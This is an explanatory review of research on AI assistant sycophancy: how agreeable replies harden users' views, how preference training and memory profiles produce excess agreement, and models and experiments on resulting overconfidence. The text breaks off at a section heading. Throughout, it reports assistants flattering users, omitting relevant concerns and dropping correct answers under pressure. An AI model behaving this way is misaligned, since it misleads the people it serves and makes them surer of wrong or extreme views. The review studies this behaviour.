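# How AI Assistants That Agree With Users Change What Users Want

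## The claim that agreeing with a user also changes the user

AI assistants such as ChatGPT answer questions and hold conversations in ordinary language. Each runs on a large language model, a system trained on very large amounts of text. People use assistants to write, to program, and to get advice about health, money, relationships and work. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, cite a figure of 900 million weekly ChatGPT users in February 2026.

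AI assistants tend to agree with their users, often more than is justified. Researchers call this sycophancy, and most of their work has treated it as a problem of accuracy, in which a user states something false and the assistant goes along with it. A separate question is how agreement affects the user. It may have little effect, since the user already held the opinion. Or it may make the opinion more extreme, more certain or harder to revise, without changing which side the user takes. Experiments have produced conflicting results about the net effect.

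### One decision, three replies

Suppose a user with a steady job is thinking of leaving it to start a business. She is 60% inclined to leave. This figure describes how strongly she favours leaving, not how likely she thinks the business is to succeed. Her initial leaning, which is the direction she favours before she talks to the assistant, is towards leaving. She writes that her job is going nowhere, describes the business and asks the assistant for its opinion.

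An agreeing assistant might call the plan brave, repeat her phrase about a job going nowhere, list four reasons for leaving and offer to draft her resignation letter. A balanced assistant is instructed to present several perspectives without taking the user's side or opposing it. It would give the case for both staying and leaving, and might mention a middle course, such as selling the product at weekends first. A challenging assistant is instructed to question the user's view and offer counterarguments. It would ask how long her savings will last without revenue and why nobody has paid for the product yet.

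All three replies leave the decision to her, and none of them needs to contain a false sentence.

### Preferences, beliefs and attitudes

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, of the form "A prefers X to Y". The user, for example, slightly prefers leaving her job to staying. Such a ranking may rest on beliefs about the options, on tastes or on values. A belief concerns what is true, such as how likely the business is to survive. An attitude is a favourable or unfavourable evaluation of something, such as self-employment or gun control. In *Alignment Without Understanding*, Du, Xie and colleagues (2025) recall the classic division of attitudes into cognitive, affective and behavioural components. A choice is a single act, such as handing in her notice, and people sometimes choose against their own ranking.

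An invented example shows why the distinction matters. Suppose a user scores a successful business at 100, a failed one at 0 and her present job at 40, and thinks the business has a 45% chance of succeeding. Leaving is then worth 0.45 × 100 = 45 to her, five points more than staying. If an assistant convinces her that the chance is 60%, the margin grows to 20 points without any change in her values. The margin grows by the same amount if the assistant dwells on how stifling the job is until she scores it at 25, while she still puts the chance of success at 45%. An observer who asked only how strongly she favored leaving would see the same result in both cases.

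*Beyond Preferences* draws a similar line. In full, *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) separates preference change that comes from learning from genuine value change, after which a person is no better informed than before. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, build the separation into a formal model of a person in conversation with an AI system. In simplified notation, its core is a probability:

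$$\Pr(w', r', b' \mid w, r, b, a, m)$$

Here $w$ is the present state of the world, $r$ the person's preferences, $b$ her beliefs, $a$ the system's action and $m$ the way the system presents things. Letters with a prime stand for the world, her preferences and her beliefs one step later. Both the action and its presentation can change the probabilities of her next beliefs and preferences. Kanwal and Tran also divide preferences into layers: short-term wants, practical goals, identity and abstract values. The user may want to be rid of her manager by Friday, need a regular income, think of herself as a founder and value independence. A reply can strengthen one of these without changing the others, and researchers cannot tell which from a single survey question.

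### Deference, mirroring, sycophancy and steering

Deference means letting the user's stated view or wish settle what the assistant says or recommends. This is often right. If the user wants her logo in green, the assistant should make it green. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) extends the idea to decisions on which an AI system may have better judgement about what is right or what people will later prefer. The decision about the job is a mixed case, because the user can say how much security is worth to her, but whether anyone will buy the product doesn't depend on what she says about it.

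Mirroring means giving back the user's own views, framing or wording, whether she stated them or the assistant inferred them. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, treat sycophancy as excessive mirroring and distinguish two kinds. Agreement sycophancy flatters the user's self-image. Perspective sycophancy adopts her way of seeing the matter, possibly without endorsing it, as when a model describes a news story from a conservative angle for a conservative reader. If a user says she has "a job going nowhere" and the reply accepts that description, it mirrors her even if it then recommends caution. Users do not always say what they think, so the UK AI Security Institute's *Ask Don't Tell* counts alignment with assumed preferences and beliefs as well as stated ones.

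Sycophancy, in the sense used from here on, is agreement, validation or praise that the merits of the case do not warrant. Agreement alone does not qualify: *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) classes the validation of a correct claim as helpful. Li, Barry and colleagues (2026), in *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, offer a test with three conditions, all of which a reply must meet before they call it sycophantic:

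1. The user gives a cue, by expressing a belief, preference, assumption or view of herself, openly or by implication.
2. The reply shifts towards that cue.
3. The shift costs something in epistemic integrity, such as factual grounding, scrutiny of premises or coverage of the relevant alternatives.

The third condition matters most. Suppose the user has a year's savings and three signed contracts. A reply that encourages her to go ahead may meet the first two conditions but not the third. The same reply to someone with no savings and no customers would probably meet all three. Warmth and politeness do not count against a reply in either case.

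A reply can be sycophantic without containing a factual error. The agreeing assistant's four reasons for leaving may all be true while the reply omits the health insurance that the user would lose. Du and colleagues make the same point about flattery between people, which can be accurate as information but biased as evaluation. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) observe in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* that sycophancy can even accompany open disagreement. If the user writes that she is probably being selfish, and the assistant replies that she is not selfish at all, it has rejected her claim but affirmed her.

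Researchers have not agreed on which behaviours count as sycophancy. Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) reviewed 70 papers in *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* and asked 106 experts to rate 24 behaviours from −3 (highly non-sycophantic) to +3 (highly sycophantic). Behaviour that favours the user's positions averaged a little over 1, whether openly or through framing and omission. Behaviour directed at the user as a person averaged 1.15 when explicit, as with unwarranted praise, but only 0.14 when conveyed through tone, softened feedback or deferential language. Two studies of sycophancy may therefore examine quite different replies. Ye and colleagues note that one benchmark ranks Google's Gemini as the most sycophantic model it covers and another ranks it as the least.

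Steering is moving a user towards a position that the assistant or its developer has chosen, whereas agreement follows the direction the user has chosen. If a developer that sells accounting software to start-ups tuned its assistant to favour founding companies, the assistant's reply to this user would be steering even if it matched the agreeing reply word for word. A challenging reply is steering only if it aims at an outcome chosen in advance, such as keeping people in their jobs.

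### The case for deference, and the objection to it

Steering is what many people fear from a persuasive machine, and deference looks like the remedy. The reasoning goes as follows.

1. An assistant should not choose its users' values for them.
2. An assistant that defers to a user's view leaves her preferences as they were.
3. Deference is therefore the neutral fallback, meaning a rule that an assistant can follow when unsure what to promote, on the ground that it leaves the user's preferences unaffected.

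The first step is an attractive moral claim that the user, not a software company, should decide what security is worth to her. The conclusion also depends on the second step, which is a claim about cause and effect. This claim looks plausible because a deferring assistant doesn't favor either choice. It tells a user who leans towards leaving that leaving is reasonable, and one who leans towards staying that staying is reasonable, so it doesn't push either of them to switch.

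The objection is that reinforcing a preference also changes it, because a preference has a strength as well as a direction. If a conversation takes a user from 60% to 80% sure that she wants to quit her job, she still leans the same way, but she may resign on Monday instead of waiting a year. A second user who began at 40% might end at 20% because the assistant agreed with her leaning toward staying. The assistant would have agreed with both users, and the gap between them would have grown from 20 percentage points to 60.

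*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) raises a version of this worry over a longer timescale, warning that systems that align people strongly to their past preferences may create feedback loops that keep them there. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022) calls the broader project of building AI to satisfy human preferences futile unless its proponents acknowledge that AI can change those preferences. Kanwal and Tran go further and hold that systems which structure interaction are "never neutral". If they are right, the second step fails for deference, but it would also fail for a balanced reply, which is a problem for anyone who wants to replace deference with something neutral.

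None of this affects the first step. A defender of deference can also weaken the second step to the claim that deferring changes users less than the alternatives do. Both versions of the second step are partly empirical, and researchers must define what would count as a change before they can test either one.

### Three ways for a view to harden

The objection predicts hardening, in which a user's existing view becomes more extreme, more certain or more resistant to revision without changing direction. Hardening is a change in the user and sycophancy is a property of the reply, so either can occur without the other. A user who is 60% confident that her plan will work may see through the flattery and stay at 60%. She may also harden because the assistant found sound evidence that the plan will work, in which case hardening is not a mistake.

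**Extremity** is distance from the midpoint, so a user who goes from 60% to 75% becomes more extreme. Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, study it in political attitudes. In their first experiment, participants rated their agreement with gun control before and after a conversation. Conlon and Schwardmann study extremity in choices. They ask each participant which of two options they initially lean toward, such as sending a stranger a substantial amount of money or sending little or nothing, and later record the decision. They call the difference between the average decisions of people who leaned in opposite directions polarization. If would-be leavers end at 70% on average and would-be stayers at 35%, the gap is 35 points. A treatment polarizes choices if it widens this gap and depolarizes them if it narrows it.

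**Certainty** is how sure a person is of their view, whether that view is moderate or extreme. A user might stay at 60% but narrow their range from 40–80% to 55–65%. Researchers ask about certainty separately. Rathje and colleagues ask participants how certain they are of their attitude, and Conlon and Schwardmann ask participants how confident they are that they made the best decision for themselves. Answers to the second question need careful interpretation, because good advice should raise that kind of confidence.

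**Resistance to revision** is how little a view moves when its holder later meets a good reason against it. Suppose the user learns that a large competitor is about to open nearby. Before the conversation, the news would have lowered her estimate from 60% to 45%; now it lowers it only to 57%. To measure this resistance directly, a researcher must present a counterargument or new evidence after the conversation and record how far the view moves. The other two measures are poor substitutes, because some people who are very sure of a view drop it at the first serious objection, while some who are hesitant won't listen to one. Rathje and colleagues worry that agreeable chatbots may entrench beliefs, but the attitude outcomes they report are extremity and certainty. *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) measures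 intellectual humility, which comes closer, but this is a general disposition and reveals little about whether someone would revise a particular view.

An attitude rating or a choice made just after a conversation also differs from a lasting preference. The user might be 75% inclined toward an option at the end of the chat and back to 60% the next morning.

### Changed compared with what?

Suppose that users like her average 60% before talking to an agreeing assistant and 66% afterwards. The six-point increase may come from the assistant, from spending ten minutes thinking about the decision, or from answering the same question twice, since asking people for their preferences can shape their answers. Researchers therefore randomly assign people to the agreeable assistant or to a comparison condition. The effect is the average outcome in the first group minus the average in the second. Researchers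 use four comparison conditions.

| Comparison condition | What people in it receive | What the comparison can show |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | No conversation about the issue with an assistant | What consulting an agreeable assistant does, against deciding without one |
| Default assistant | A model without added instructions to agree or disagree | What extra agreement adds to an ordinary model |
| Balanced assistant | Several perspectives, with no side taken | What taking the user's side does, against taking no side |
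| Challenging assistant | Questions and counterarguments | How far apart agreement and opposition leave people |

The choice of comparison group can determine the reported effect. Suppose the agreeing group ends at 66%, a group without AI also at 66%, a balanced group at 60% and a challenging group at 52%. The agreeing assistant then has a measured effect of zero, six or fourteen points, depending on the comparison. The challenging assistant produced the entire fourteen-point difference in this example, since the agreeing group matches the group without AI. Conlon and Schwardmann criticize the experiment by Cheng and colleagues because it compared a sycophantic AI with an anti-sycophantic one, which does not identify the effect of talking to an AI relative to deciding without it.

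Ibrahim and colleagues chose a balanced comparison for a related reason. They wanted to isolate any effect of affirmation, and challenge may have effects of its own. They gave every version of their assistant the same instructions on tone and style and varied only how it responded to the user's views. They call the middle version "neutral", but "balanced" is safer because a reply that takes no side can still influence a user who already has a view.

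People without an AI get neither the conversation nor the agreement, so comparing them with users of an agreeable AI can't separate the effects of the two. Hedrih (2026) reports in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* that the gun-control experiment by Rathje and colleagues dealt with this by having its control group chat with the model about owning dogs and cats. This keeps the conversation but removes anything relevant to gun control. A default assistant may already lean towards agreement, in which case comparing it with a more agreeable version understates the effect of agreement.

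## Why assistants come to agree with and mirror their users

Ordinary assistants tend to agree with users partly because developers train them on judgements about which answers are better, and those judgements can favour answers that agree with the user. Assistants also receive information about the user along with her question, and a model that can infer her views can echo them. Most of the evidence on both points is about what models write rather than how users change.

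### From approval to agreement

A language model starts out as a predictor of text. Developers commonly turn it into an assistant in three steps:

1. People see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one.
2. A second model, the reward model, learns from these choices to score answers, with higher scores for the kind that people tend to pick.
3. The developer adjusts the assistant so that its answers earn higher scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model.

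Assistants can learn to agree with users without anyone asking for it. If raters pick agreeing answers a little more often than their quality warrants, the reward model gives agreement a higher score, and training produces more of it.

Take the user who is thinking of leaving her job, and call the agreeing reply A and the balanced reply B. In the usual method, the difference between their scores $r_A$ and $r_B$ determines how often raters should prefer A:

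$$\Pr(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

Suppose raters choose A in 55% of comparisons. The score difference is then ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2. If training reaches its optimum, the odds that the assistant writes A instead of B become

$$\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi(B)} = \frac{\pi_0(A)}{\pi_0(B)}\, e^{(r_A-r_B)/\beta}$$

where $\pi_0$ gives the original model's probabilities and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. If the original model wrote both replies equally often and $\beta$ is 0.1, the odds rise to about 7.4 to 1. The assistant now agrees 88% of the time, although the raters were split 55 to 45. Real training stops short of the optimum, and scores reflect many qualities besides agreement, so these figures only illustrate how a weak preference among raters can become a strong habit in a model.

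Sharma, Tong and colleagues gave an early version of this account in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023). They found sycophancy in five assistants and suggested human preference data as a possible cause. Jain and colleagues recount that the models often dropped a correct answer when the user merely asked whether they were sure.

### What raters reward

In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, researchers at Meta measured how strongly raters favour agreement, using three datasets of human choices between answers. A language model first labelled each claim a user had made, for instance as valid, contested, unsupported or invalid. It then rated the answer on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. The researchers' categories cover what an answer endorses, which may be a factual claim, a moral judgement, the user's view of herself, her work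 or her actions, or a claim about the nature of AI. They also cover how the answer endorses it, including by leaving out a relevant concern, matching the user's certainty or giving way under pressure. The model agreed with human labels about 92% of the time.

| Dataset | Who chose between the answers | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
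| HH-RLHF (Anthropic) | Crowdworkers playing the user | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | Users of a public site that compares models | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 |

Ties were the most common result in all three datasets. When the answers differed, people picked the more agreeable one about 59% of the time in the first two datasets and 52% in the third. Much of this preference was justified, because it appeared where the user's claim was valid. When a user's moral or interpersonal claim was invalid, people still favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and 3.4 in HH-RLHF, but in Community Alignment they favoured the less agreeable answer by 2.3 points.

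The Meta researchers conclude that whether annotators prefer flattery depends on who is judging and what the task requires of them. This makes annotators' preferences a weaker explanation for flattery by assistants, but training can still amplify a weak preference. The researchers also note that a model rewarded for agreeing with users who are right may learn to associate agreement in general with reward.

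In *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction*, Eder, Lechner and Jakesch (2026) asked 1,000 people in the UK to rate an assistant after a conversation, rather than choose between two answers. Each participant gave an opinion on one of five topics, such as space exploration or higher taxes on the rich, and then discussed it for a few minutes with OpenAI's GPT-5. The researchers had randomly instructed the model to argue for or against it. Participants rated the assistant as more competent, trustworthy, warm and persuasive when it shared their view, though the correlations were modest, at roughly 0.2 to 0.3.

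Participants answered the opinion questions again after the conversation, and their opinions had changed more if the assistant had disagreed with them. So people gave higher persuasiveness ratings to the assistants that changed their opinions less. But the experiment had no group that skipped the conversation, so part of this pattern could be regression to the mean, since people with strong opinions tend to give milder answers the second time even without a conversation in between.

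Eder and colleagues explain the ratings by similarity-attraction, the tendency to like those who resemble us. Their results support this only in part, because introverted participants rated an introverted assistant lower than extroverted participants did. The ratings could also have a cause unrelated to liking, since someone who believes a claim is true will naturally take agreement with it as a sign of competence. The experiment cannot separate these explanations, but under either one, a developer who trains on such ratings rewards agreement.

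### What training does with the signal

Developers can also replace human raters with a language model that scores answers against a written rubric. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, the Meta researchers had Anthropic's Claude Opus write rubrics for values such as supportiveness and social harmony. The researchers did not mention sycophancy, but some of the rubrics rewarded it. The one for social harmony favoured answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

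The researchers then trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, separately on rubrics for 20 such values and on 20 that prioritized the opposite values. After 1,000 training steps, models trained on the first set agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of test replies, compared with 36.9% for the second set. The gap had been 0.3 points after ten steps. But a neutral rubric produced 37.9%, so the kind-sounding rubrics added two points. The researchers had also picked values that seemed likely to show the effect, and when they drew 20 values at random, the gap sometimes reversed. Careless rubrics can train a model to agree, but this experiment doesn't show that they explain much of the sycophancy in commercial assistants.

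Pan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *User-Assistant Bias in LLMs*, looked for a more basic habit. In their test, the user and the assistant give conflicting information about something arbitrary. The user's message might set x at 12 and the assistant's at 47, after which the model has to state x. Neither side has a better claim to be right, and the researchers balanced the order in which the two values appear. The score is

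$$\frac{N_{\text{user}}-N_{\text{assistant}}}{N_{\text{user}}+N_{\text{assistant}}}$$

where the two counts are the answers that match the user's value and the assistant's value. It runs from −1 to +1, and a score of +0.8 means that the model sided with the user nine times out of ten.

Among 26 commercial models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 scored close to +0.8, and most of Anthropic's Claude-3 models also favoured the user. The newer Claude-4 and GPT-5 models showed little or no bias towards the user, and models from DeepSeek, Google and xAI did not clearly lean either way. Because another 26 models were open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them, Pan and colleagues could compare versions from different stages of training. Models trained only to predict text were close to neutral. Versions trained to follow instructions strongly favoured the user, while versions trained to reason step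 by step before answering barely did.

To find out why models favour the user's number, Pan and colleagues trained two open-weight models further. Training on human preference data, including HH-RLHF, increased the bias in both models, and training on worked examples of reasoning reduced it. This fills a gap in the Meta study, which examined human choices but did not train a model on them. The bias is not quite the same as sycophancy, and a dataset that other researchers had built to reduce sycophancy hardly changed the bias score. But the two seem to be related, because when Pan and colleagues trained models to prefer the user's answers in these puzzles about numbers and colours, the same models sided with the user more often in debates about philosophy and public policy.

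GPT-4o had the highest score in that test. In April 2025, OpenAI rolled it back to an earlier version because of sycophancy and published a post-mortem, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*. If the rollback reduced the sycophancy, the excess came from something OpenAI had changed, not from a property that all language models share.

### Mirroring from context

Training can explain why models tend to agree with users in general, but to mirror a particular user, a model needs information about her. Many assistants now keep a memory profile, a short summary of details from earlier conversations, and supply it to the model with each new question. If the profile of the user in our example records that she thinks of herself as a founder, it gives the model a hint about which answer she would welcome, even when she words her question about quitting neutrally.

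Jain and colleagues had 38 students in the United States use a chatbot for two weeks for whatever they would normally ask. The students sent an average of 90 queries each. The researchers then asked five models for advice on ten everyday conflicts, adapted from posts in which a Reddit forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong. They counted an answer as agreement sycophancy if it did not suggest that the person was at fault. Without any context, the rate ranged from 30% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to 73% for GPT 4.1 Mini. Adding a memory profile drawn from a student's conversations raised the rate by an estimated 45 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 for GPT 4.1 Mini. The rate for GPT 5.1 did not change significantly.

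Not all of that increase is a response to the person. The full conversations contain more about each student than the profile does, but they raised the rate by only 2 to 12 points in the same three models. The profile came with an instruction to personalize the answer, which probably explains some of the difference. Even filler conversations unrelated to the student raised agreement by 9 points in Gemini 2.5 Pro and 15 in Llama 4 Scout.

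To measure mimicry of the user's perspective, the students rated how closely the model's short explanations of government policies matched their own politics. Giving the model the conversations as context made no significant difference by itself. The match improved only where the model could infer the student's politics from them, by a quarter to half a point on a four-point scale when the inference was very accurate. The prompts asked only for a policy on a topic such as trade or immigration, so a user can get answers that reflect her own politics without asking for them.

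In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, placing a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 points across 14 models. The effect ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference, and a long technical conversation slightly lowered the rate, unlike the filler in the student experiment. The researchers also varied how open the user seemed to disagreement. Without a profile, the models agreed inappropriately in 34% of replies to users who seemed closed to disagreement and 14% of replies to users who seemed open to it. People who are hard to persuade may therefore hear the fewest objections.

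Personalization can also make a model more critical. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (Kelley and Riedl, 2026) compared nine models' answers to questions from five datasets, with and without an invented description of the user covering traits such as age, education and personality. Another model judged most of the results. On open-ended personal advice, the personalized answer was more emotionally validating in 66% of pairs and more hedged in 70%, but more accepting of the user's framing in only 27%. The models tended to use the description to question how the user had presented the problem. In debates, however, the personalized answer was more open to the user's position in 70% of pairs.

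Kelley and Riedl attribute the contrast to the model's role, as an adviser in one case and a peer in the other. This is plausible, but the two sets of questions also differ in topic and format. Kelley and Riedl also had one model defend a position against another for ten rounds. The defender gave in more often when rebuttals drew on the opponent's supposed personal experience, but not when it was simply given the opponent's personal details.

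On conflicts from the same Reddit forum, Kelley and Riedl found that personalization did not change how models assigned blame, whereas Jain and colleagues' study of students found large increases in answers that blamed no one. The two studies used mostly different models, but they also personalized them differently. Jain and colleagues supplied profiles drawn from the students' real conversations and instructed the models to personalize, while Kelley and Riedl supplied invented personas without that instruction. A developer's instructions for using information about a user may matter more than whether the model has that information.

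### When users' views return to the training data

If assistants change what their users think, and developers train later models on what those users write and approve of, the two influences form a loop. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) models this loop mathematically. In the model, several users each estimate an unknown quantity from their own noisy observations, and one AI adviser pools their beliefs and reports the result back to everyone. The users treat the report as independent evidence, although it already contains their own earlier beliefs, so they count the same evidence twice and become too confident. The adviser then learns from their inflated confidence and passes it on again.

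Let $N$ be the number of users plus the adviser, $\lambda_1$ the weight the adviser gives to each user's belief and $\lambda_2$ the weight each user gives to the adviser's. Qiu and colleagues prove that the group fails to settle on the truth, with probability one, when

$$(N-1)\lambda_1\lambda_2 > 1$$

The left-hand side is the factor by which borrowed confidence grows in one trip around the loop. With 100 users, two weights slightly above 0.1 are enough to cross the threshold. Past it, confidence grows exponentially while each new observation adds only a fixed amount of evidence, so later observations hardly change anyone's beliefs.

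The threshold is less alarming than it looks because people tend to discount others' opinions more as a group grows, as Qiu and colleagues point out, and because the model leaves out fact-checking and anything an AI system learns independently of its users. With one user and one personalized assistant, $N-1$ is 1, so the loop runs away only if at least one of them gives the other's belief more weight than its own evidence.

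A shared adviser draws everyone towards a single view, unlike an assistant that agrees with each user separately. In a simulation in the same paper, 100 copies of a small language model played people with opinions on a contested topic and repeatedly consulted an "authority" that summarized what they all thought. On each of four topics, the group ended up bunched near one extreme. But the researchers had told these simulated people how far to trust the authority, so the result is weak evidence of how real users would respond.

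To study real behaviour, the researchers used WildChat, a year of conversations between about 167,000 users and ChatGPT models on a third-party site. They measured the variety of concepts in users' messages, concentrating on morality, politics and religion. If each new model version strengthens the feedback loop between users and models, variety should turn downwards when the site switches to that version. This happened on the main measure at all three switches they could examine. Over the whole year, variety fell in users' messages to GPT-4 but rose in those to GPT-3.5 Turbo. When the researchers followed the most active 1% of users individually, all six measures showed a loss of variety after updates, but only two of these results were statistically significant, and the result on the main measure was not.

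Qiu and colleagues call this evidence preliminary and are not certain why the drops occur. Variety might have fallen only because people began using the chatbot for a narrower set of tasks. The measure also tracks which concepts users mention, not what they believe about them, so two people who both write about abortion may hold opposite views as firmly as before. As a better test, the researchers suggest a browser extension that alters chatbot replies for randomly chosen users. This would at least separate the effect of the replies from everything else that changes when a new model comes out.

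## Two models of how agreement raises a rational user's confidence

In two mathematical models from 2026, users who reason correctly and don't want flattery still become too confident after talking to an agreeable assistant, because they misjudge how it chooses the evidence it presents. Both models are about beliefs, so they apply to a preference only to the extent that it depends on beliefs.

### How far evidence should move a belief

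Bayes' rule gives the correct change in a belief when new evidence arrives. It is simplest in terms of odds, which are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A user who is 60% confident that her business plan will work has odds of 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. Each piece of evidence has a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of meeting that evidence if the plan will work, divided by the probability of meeting it if the plan will fail. The rule multiplies the two:

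$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \text{likelihood ratio}$$

Suppose the user asks a friend in the trade, who mentions that demand is growing. If the friend would respond encouragingly to 60% of plans that work and 40% of plans that fail, the likelihood ratio is 0.6/0.4, which is again 1.5. The user's odds rise to 2.25, or a confidence of 69%.

Now suppose an assistant gives her five encouraging points, and she treats each one as independent evidence of the same strength as the friend's remark. Her odds become

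$$1.5 \times 1.5^5 \approx 11.4$$

which is a confidence of about 92%.

Her arithmetic is right, but the ratio of 1.5 may be wrong. If the assistant looked for encouraging points because she sounded keen, and could have found five equally good ones for a plan that was going to fail, the ratio is 1 and her confidence should stay at 60%. How much she can learn from a true statement depends partly on what the assistant would have said if the facts had been different.

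Few people do this arithmetic in their heads. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) applies the rule to language models' answers as a standard for whether a change is warranted, not as a description of how the models behave. The two models of users instead assume a user who follows the rule perfectly, to test whether good reasoning is enough to protect her.

### Evidence drawn from the user's own hypothesis

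*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) treats sycophancy as a fault in sampling. In its model, a user states a hypothesis. An unbiased assistant would ignore the hypothesis and reply with an example from the real world, but the sycophantic assistant replies with one from an imaginary world in which the hypothesis is true. The user doesn't know this, so she updates her beliefs as if the example were real and then states a hypothesis again.

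The model also assumes that users voice hypotheses in proportion to their beliefs. Someone who is 60% confident that the plan will work says so 60% of the time, and the other 40% of the time says it will fail.

Write $p(h)$ for the user's present belief in hypothesis $h$, $h^*$ for the hypothesis she voices and $d$ for the example she receives. Her new belief is

$$p(h \mid d) = \frac{p(d \mid h)\,p(h)}{\sum_{h'} p(d \mid h')\,p(h')}$$

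To find the average new belief across many such users, multiply this by how often the assistant produces each example, and add up the results. The assistant draws from the hypothesis that the user voiced, so it produces $d$ with probability $\sum_{h^*} p(d \mid h^*)\,p(h^*)$. This is the same sum as the one under the fraction. The two cancel, and what remains is

$$\sum_d p(d \mid h)\,p(h) = p(h)$$

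The average belief is exactly where it started, and the same holds after every later round.

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 users, each is 60% confident that the same plan will work, and each example they receive multiplies or divides their odds by 1.5. In the first round, 600 users say the plan will work, and 360 of them receive an encouraging example. The other 400 say it will fail, and 160 of them receive an encouraging example. Confidence therefore rises to 69% for 520 users and falls to 50% for 480, so the average stays at 60%.

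An honest source would also leave the expected average at 60% if nobody yet knew whether the plan was good. But if the plan is going to fail, an honest source gives encouraging examples to only 400 of the 1,000 users, so the average falls to 57.7% and keeps falling in later rounds. With the sycophantic assistant, the average stays at 60% whether the plan is good or bad.

Each individual user's belief, however, concentrates on a single answer as the rounds go on. About 600 of the 1,000 users end up almost certain that the plan will work, and about 400 end up almost certain that it will fail. The quality of the plan has no influence on which group a user ends up in. A researcher who looked only at the average would see no effect, which matters for anyone who hopes to use deference as a neutral fallback.

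Whether the average stays constant depends on how users choose what to say. If all 1,000 voiced the view they thought more likely, they would all begin by saying that the plan will work. The assistant would encourage 600 of them, and the average would rise to 61.5%. If they kept to this habit, about two thirds would eventually become certain that the plan will work. *Culture and biology in the origins of linguistic structure* (Kirby, 2017) reviews closely related mathematics, which Griffiths helped to develop, about how languages pass from one generation of learners to the next. There too, learners who always pick the most probable hypothesis amplify their initial bias. Real users probably do some of both, since people express doubts as well as convictions, but someone asking for advice on a plan she likes will mostly speak in its favor.

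### The number-rule experiment

Batista and Griffiths tested the idea on 557 people with a version of a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason published in 1960. In Wason's version, people had to find the rule behind the numbers 2-4-6 by proposing further triples. They mostly proposed triples that fitted their own guess, such as 8-10-12 for "even numbers going up by two". These triples also fitted the true rule, "increasing numbers", so people took them as confirmation of a guess that was too narrow.

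In the new version, the assistant rather than the participant supplied the triples. The rule was that all three numbers had to be even. Participants first saw 2-4-6, guessed the rule, and rated from 0 to 100 how likely their guess was to be correct. The assistant, a version of GPT-5.1, then gave a second triple and later a third, and participants guessed and rated again after each one. The conditions differed only in the instructions given to the assistant.

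| Condition | How the assistant behaved | Share who found the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Gave even-number triples from a fixed list, whatever the guess | 29.5% |
| Disconfirming | Gave triples that fitted the rule but broke the guess | 14.1% |
| Agreeable | Praised the participant's thinking, with no instruction about triples | 11.8% |
| Confirming | Gave triples that fitted both the rule and the guess | 8.4% |
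| Default | Ran the game with no instruction about how to choose triples | 5.9% |

Participants were five times as likely to find the rule with random triples as with the default assistant. The evidence for the other differences in the table is weaker. The difference between the confirming and disconfirming conditions could be due to chance, and the difference between the default and disconfirming conditions was barely significant on a one-sided test.

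The changes in confidence were larger. Between the first rating and the last, average confidence rose by 9.5 points in the confirming condition and 5.4 with the default assistant. It fell by 20.6 points in the disconfirming condition and 56.8 with random triples. Among people who never found the rule, confidence rose by 10.5 points in the confirming condition and fell by 15.8 in the disconfirming one, so the confirming triples made people surer of wrong answers.

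In the random condition, 16.1% of people left without giving a final rating, compared with 1.8% in the confirming condition, perhaps because seeing one guess after another fail is discouraging. This difference can't account for the main results. If everyone who left the random condition had kept their confidence unchanged, the average fall in confidence would still have been about 48 points. If a similar share left before giving a final guess, and none of them would have found the rule, the discovery rate would have been about 25%.

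Batista and Griffiths conclude that the default assistant behaved just like one instructed to confirm. Their evidence is a test that counted the two conditions as equivalent if they differed by up to 11.3 points in confidence and 11.9 points in discovery. Both margins are about twice the default assistant's figures of 5.4 and 5.9, so conditions that differed quite a lot could have passed.

It is also unclear whether the default assistant was agreeing with the participant. A language model given 2-4-6 might well continue with 8-10-12 regardless of the participant's guess, because such sequences usually continue that way. Batista and Griffiths list this tendency to produce plausible continuations among the possible causes, along with training on human approval. Another condition in which the assistant chose its triples without seeing the guess would have helped to separate these causes.

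Praise seems to have mattered less than the choice of examples. People whose assistant was told to praise them found the rule about as often as those in the disconfirming condition. Random triples led to twice as many discoveries as disconfirming ones. This is probably because a disconfirming triple such as 2-8-14 rules out "going up by two" but still suggests "going up by equal steps", whereas a random triple such as 14-6-22 rules out both.

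The experiment measured confidence in a belief about an arbitrary rule, after about five minutes, with nothing at stake. It supports the claim that selected examples can make people surer of a wrong answer. Batista and Griffiths leave open whether they would do so for a political opinion or a career decision, where people bring far more knowledge of their own.

### A conversation in rounds

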